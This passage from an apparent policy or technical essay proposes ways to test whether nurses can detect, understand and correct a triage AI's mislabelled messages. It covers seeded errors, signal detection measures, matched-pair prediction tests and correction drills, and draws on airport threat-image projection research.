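Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28 out of 71. That total alone would show that oversight was poor, but not how to improve it. Participants could edit the code freely and fixed 26 of the 30 recognised defects in the table, so better tools for correction would have helped little. The larger problem was that many checks were too general. In 23 tasks, participants ran checks that could not reveal the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five others, they misread evidence that revealed the defect.

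Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks in which the defect remained. An assessor would therefore learn very little from a questionnaire on whether nurses feel able to oversee the tool.

### Testing detection with seeded errors

AESIA's guide recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs in a test environment. The deployer would use it before launch and in training to see whether staff trust the system too much. In the guide's insulin pump example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor must identify the problem, mark the dose as erroneous and enter the right one. A tester could score the marking and the correction separately, although the guide doesn't suggest this. It also doesn't specify how many errors to include or what the pass mark should be.

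For the triage tool, the company could add a "doubtful" button that doesn't move the message. A nurse who presses it has detected a possible error, whatever she does next. The tester counts *hits* (wrong labels she flags) and *false alarms* (correct labels she flags).

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to overseers who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs. The theory separates *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, from *response bias*, a person's general readiness to call an output wrong. The usual measure of sensitivity is

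d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. A person who flags right and wrong outputs equally often has a d′ of 0, even if she flags nearly everything.

Suppose one nurse flags 70% of the wrong labels and 5% of the right ones. Her d′ is 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.2. A colleague flags 90% of the wrong labels and 30% of the right ones, for a d′ of about 1.8. The colleague catches more errors because she flags more messages, but she is worse at telling wrong labels from right ones. A clinic might still prefer her if missed emergencies are much worse than extra work, so a tester should report the two rates as well as d′. The rates are also needed when a nurse catches every seeded error, because z(1) is infinite and d′ can't be calculated without an adjustment.

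Airports have long used a kind of seeded error to test their security screeners. X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener responds. The EU's 2015 aviation security rules, published on EUR-Lex, forbid any sign that a fictional threat is about to appear, and require the system to be able to store each screener's results for at least 12 months.

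*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. Screeners who found more of the inserted threats were also more likely to find the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. This is good evidence that seeded errors can measure a skill that matters at work. But screeners found 79% of the smuggled items and a larger share of the inserted images. Some of the inserted images may have been too easy, since screeners in an earlier study judged about a third of such images unrealistic.

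The airport data also lacked usable false alarm rates, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate sensitivity. A screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. Similarly, a clinic that counted only hits would reward nurses for flagging everything.

The tester must also decide how common the errors should be. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people find a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contain one than when 50% do. They also raise fewer false alarms, because they become less willing to say that a target is present. Nurses would probably catch a larger share of wrong labels in a test where half the labels are wrong than in a clinic where one in fifty is.

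### Testing explanation by asking for predictions

A nurse can recognise a wrong label from her medical knowledge alone, so detecting the error doesn't show that she understands the tool. Predicting when the tool will fail is a better sign that she does. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a tool that monitors AI systems for unfairness, and suggests that experienced users might eventually predict which cases will produce unfair outputs. This is a hoped-for benefit of the monitor, but an assessor could turn it into a test.

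The test could use pairs of messages that are medically equivalent. In one, a woman late in pregnancy describes a pounding head and sparkles in her vision. The other is identical except that she also asks whether she can take Tylenol. The testers run both through the tool and keep the pairs in which it marks one message urgent and the other routine. They then ask nurses which message the tool got wrong. Medical knowledge doesn't help, because both women need urgent care. A nurse who has learned from the tool's explanations that it gives painkillers too much weight will choose correctly.

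Someone who guesses will get about 10 of 20 pairs right, and has only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more. Fifteen would therefore be a reasonable minimum score to show that a nurse understands the tool. The pairs must involve several different faults, or she could pass by learning a single trick.

The second part tests whether explanations improve decisions. The testers randomly assign nurses to see labels with or without explanations, and count separately how many wrong and right labels each group rejects. The separate counts matter because accuracy can improve even if people don't catch more errors. The 101 radiologists, for example, were more accurate with step-by-step reasoning but followed wrong diagnoses about as often as without it.

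Suppose 20 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and explanations lead nurses to reject 60% of the wrong labels instead of 50%, and 5% of the correct ones instead of 4%. The nurses then catch two more errors but also reject about ten more correct labels. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

An explanation might help a nurse predict the tool's failures without improving the nurse's decisions. The company would then have no evidence that the explanation reduces risk when nurses use the tool, though it may still help engineers find the cause of an error.

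### Testing correction by revealing the errors

To test correction without detection, the tester tells the overseers which outputs are wrong. For example, a nurse gets 20 messages and learns that the tool has mislabelled all of them. She then has to protect the patients with her normal login, permissions and colleagues.

The test has two useful versions. In one, the tester tells a nurse only that a label is wrong, and she has to work out the right one, so the test includes her medical skill. In the other, the tester also tells her the right label, so any failure must come from the software, her permissions, the staffing or her willingness to act. The nurse with the locked queue would correct none of the 20 messages in either version, and the tester would find this out within an hour.

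The tester should first measure the correction rate, then check how the corrections affect other patients, because moving 20 messages to the top of the urgent queue may delay the messages already there.

The second measure is the time it takes to reach a safe state, compared with the time available. Before the test, doctors should decide how soon each patient needs help. Timing starts when the tool produces the label, because the patient's condition can worsen before the nurse notices the error. The tester should report the share of corrections made in time, because an average can hide a long delay. If nine corrections take five minutes each and one takes six hours, the average is about 40 minutes, which meets a one-hour limit even though one patient waited six hours.

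Varying how late nurses learn of the error would also help. If a patient needs help within an hour, some nurses could learn of the wrong label at once, others after 30 minutes and others after 50. The results would show how late a nurse can detect an error and still correct it. A test of flight 302's hand wheel at low speed would have missed the problem.

Finally, the tester has to check whether the correction reversed the effects of the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents on long tasks, notes that restoring a system's state can fail to undo consequences outside the system, and suggests measuring the effects that remain and their cost. In the clinic, a wrong label may have triggered an automatic reply that promises an answer in two days. Moving the message does not unsend the reply, which may already have reassured the patient. The tester should list everything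 the label triggered and check each item after the nurse has finished. A test of a stop button needs the same check for messages the tool has already mislabelled.

The clinic and the company could test system correction with a drill. Nurses would report four seeded errors of the same kind, and the tester would record whether the clinic noticed the pattern, when it told the company, and when somebody protected the patients. Once the company had a repair, it would run the old errors and a fresh set of ordinary messages through the new version to count how many errors the repair corrected and how many ordinary messages it disrupted.

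The table shows which parts of these tests come from published work or existing practice.

| Test | Published or already in use | Added here |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Seeded errors, signal detection measures, and recording doubts separately from decisions | Combining them at a realistic rate of errors |
| Explanation | The idea that users may learn to predict failures, and experiments with and without explanations | Matched pairs, and measuring prediction and decisions together |
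| Correction | Correction rates and measures of remaining effects | Revealing the errors, varying how late overseers learn of them, and using their real permissions |

### A worked example

Suppose the triage tool labels 10,000 messages and gets 200 wrong. Nurses notice 70% of the wrong labels. They defer to the tool in 20% of those cases, and in the other 80% they understand it well enough to trust their own judgement. They correct half of the errors in this second group in time.

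200 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 56

The nurses therefore fix 28% of the tool's errors, although each individual rate is at least 50%. Testing detection alone would have suggested that oversight worked fairly well.

They also flag 5% of the 9,800 correct labels, or 490, which gives them a d′ of about 2.2. They override a fifth of these, creating 98 new errors. Oversight has therefore raised the clinic's number of wrong labels from 200 to 242 (200 − 56 + 98).

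But the errors may not be equally serious. If a corrected error is on average worth *v* new ones, oversight is worthwhile only if 56 × *v* is at least 98, which means *v* is at least 1.75. That value is easy to defend if most corrections move emergencies out of the routine queue and most new errors move harmless messages forward, but harder if nurses sometimes move real emergencies into the routine queue.

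Separate tests allow the company to compare possible improvements.

| Change | Errors fixed | New errors | Lowest *v* at which oversight pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 98 | 1.75 |
| Nurses correct 90% in time instead of 50% | 101 | 98 | 0.97 |
| Nurses override a tenth of their false alarms instead of a fifth | 56 | 49 | 0.88 |
| Nurses flag more readily and notice 90% of errors, with the same d′ | 72 | 367 | 5.1 |

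The last change raises detection from 70% to 90%, but if the nurses are no better at telling right labels from wrong ones, they will also flag about 19% of the right labels. A manager might cause this by telling them to be more suspicious. It would be better to speed up corrections or give nurses a quick way to check a doubtful label before they override it.

The calculation leaves out the cost of the nurses' time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. Two triage tools with almost the same accuracy could therefore need quite different numbers of nurses.

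Multiplying rates from separate tests also assumes that the 80% and 50% apply to the errors nurses actually notice. Those errors may be easier to understand and correct than the rest, in which case the product is too low. It may be too high if nurses notice errors late and have little time left to correct them. The company should therefore also run one trial from start to finish, without telling nurses which labels are wrong, and compare the result with 56. A large difference would mean that the separate tests had missed something.

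### How many seeded errors are enough

If nurses catch 90% of errors and each attempt is independent, the probability that they catch 29 in a row is 0.9<sup>29</sup>, or about 4.7%. Catching 29 in a row therefore supports a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% confidence. To support a rate of at least 95%, they need to catch 59 in a row, since 0.95<sup>59</sup> is about 4.9%.

Requiring nurses to catch all 29 errors keeps the test short but makes it strict. Nurses who really catch 95% of errors would manage it only about 23% of the time, so the test would fail most good tools. A company could allow for one miss by using more errors. Catching 45 of 46 supports a 90% rate, and 92 of 93 supports 95%. The company should choose the number in advance, because one that keeps adding errors until the figures look good will eventually pass by luck.

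The main weakness of such a test is that its items may not be independent. For example, 29 messages about Tylenol and headaches test almost the same thing 29 times. The choice of errors also matters. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the seeded defects depending on the task, so a company could greatly change its result by choosing easy or hard errors. The seeded errors should come from the tool's known failures in proportion to how often they occur, with extra examples of the most dangerous ones.

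Attempts by the same nurse aren't independent. Suppose ten nurses see about three seeded errors each and catch them all. If nurses in general tend to catch either every error or none, the roughly 30 catches count as only ten independent observations, which support a detection rate of at least about 74%. It is better for many nurses to see a few errors each than for one nurse to see them all.

### Objections to testing people

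Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that experiments take considerable resources. The cost would probably be hardest for small companies to bear. The detection test itself needn't be expensive. If one label in fifty is wrong, a test with 29 seeded errors needs 1,450 messages. At 30 seconds per message, checking them takes about 12 hours of nurses' time, or a little over an hour each for ten nurses. Writing realistic messages and getting doctors to agree on the right labels would probably cost more. An industry association or public body could do this once for all triage tools, though it would have to keep the messages secret and add errors specific to each tool.

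The cost of testing is harder to limit for AI agents that carry out tasks in many steps. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that testing them thoroughly is too expensive for most organisations that deploy them, and that nobody can list all their possible failures in advance. This is a strong reason not to treat a test before sale as sufficient, but it doesn't justify skipping the correction test. A company doesn't need to predict every mistake to check whether people can stop an agent and undo its actions.

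People may also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. Participants in the programming study fixed 28% of the seeded defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. One participant had begun to think "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice and differences between tasks may explain part of the improvement. Any extra alertness may also have been brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct output came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

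*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its protocol checks AI judgement in science against known answers by introducing one known error and comparing neutral conditions with ones that ask for an audit. An assessor could likewise give some nurses neutral instructions and ask others to audit the labels. Suppose nurses catch 85% of wrong labels when auditing but 40% when just answering messages. They know how to recognise the errors but don't normally look for them, so a smaller workload or a well-timed prompt would help more than a course on pre-eclampsia.

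Being observed will still affect nurses somewhat, even with neutral instructions. An assessor should therefore treat a good result as the most that nurses are likely to achieve at work. A bad result is more conclusive, because nurses who miss errors while being watched are unlikely to do better on a busy shift.

The nurses in the company's test also won't be the ones at the clinic, and skill can matter a great deal. In the programming study, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The company should report results separately for nurses with and without relevant experience, and state in its instructions which qualifications the tested nurses had. A clinic that gave the job to receptionists would then know that the results didn't apply to them.

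Fairness is harder to test, because seeded errors require a known right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum point out that a system can't satisfy all the definitions of fairness at once. They ask whether a monitoring tool has succeeded if it detects only one kind of unfairness. A test can show whether overseers notice breaches of a stated definition, though it can't determine which definition is right. An employer that had adopted a rule on selection rates could seed 100 recommendations that together broke it, and see whether recruiters noticed. It would have to give them combined figures. The assessor should report the result as detection of breaches of that rule, not as proof of fairness in general.

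Some cases have no agreed answer under any rule, such as the choice between a patient in severe pain and one with a lump that might be cancer. Testers should leave these cases out of the hit and false alarm rates, but could still use them to see whether nurses recognise a difficult case and ask for a second opinion.

An update or a change of staff can make the results out of date. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that it is unclear how often to repeat the tests. The company needn't repeat all of them each time. If the company retrains the model, the tool may make different errors, so the company should repeat the detection and explanation tests with errors from the new version. If a clinic changes who may move messages, only the correction test is out of date. The seeded errors also need replacing, because people learn to recognise them. Airport screeners' scores rose over the four years that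 Buser and colleagues studied. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year, but the researchers still could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or just more familiar with the images.

Testing is costly and gives imperfect results, but Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without a concrete standard, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify after the fact whatever it had done. A company that sets its pass marks before the test can't do this.

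### Before sale, at the clinic and in use

Before sale, the company can test everything that depends on the product. It can check whether an override moves the message, whether a halt leaves any emergency in the wrong queue, and whether nurses similar to the expected users detect errors and benefit from explanations. The correction test should come first because it needs only about 20 messages. The company has to guess the clinic's permissions and workload, so it should test several versions of these, including one in which the supervisor is away.

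When the clinic sets up the tool, it should repeat the correction test with its own staff and settings. The clinic creates the locked queue, so no one could discover it before this point. AESIA also expects deployers to use the forced error mode at this stage. A short session with a few seeded errors for each nurse could reveal that the clinic's nurses do much worse than those in the company's trial, though it can't establish a precise detection rate.

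Testing in normal use is more controversial. AESIA would restrict forced errors to test environments because they could cause real errors. Airports do insert fictional threats during live screening. This is fairly safe because the machine identifies the fictional threat immediately after the screener responds or fails to respond, and she then examines the real bag without it.

The clinic could follow the airports' example, provided it never changed the label on a real patient's message. It could put an invented message with a wrong label into the routine queue, and tell the nurse it was a test as soon as she flagged it or passed over it. The clinic would have to remove the message before it took up an obstetrician's time. Nurses should know that the clinic does this, but not when.

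The insertions might also help people spot rare real targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments on whether they do. But Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only through the insertion system may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. They recommend continuing covert tests with real objects. A clinic could do the equivalent by having an actor send a message through the normal patient portal, which would test the whole route from the message to the phone call.

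The results need careful handling if they affect individuals. In the airport study, a screener needed to see about 125 fictional threats on average before her score was reliable enough for a rough comparison with others. Buser and colleagues recommend a higher standard of reliability for decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took about 214 threats. A clinic that sent each nurse ten invented messages a month would need almost two years to reach that number. It could judge the tool and the workload much sooner by pooling the results of all its nurses, but it shouldn't discipline a nurse for missing two messages in one month.
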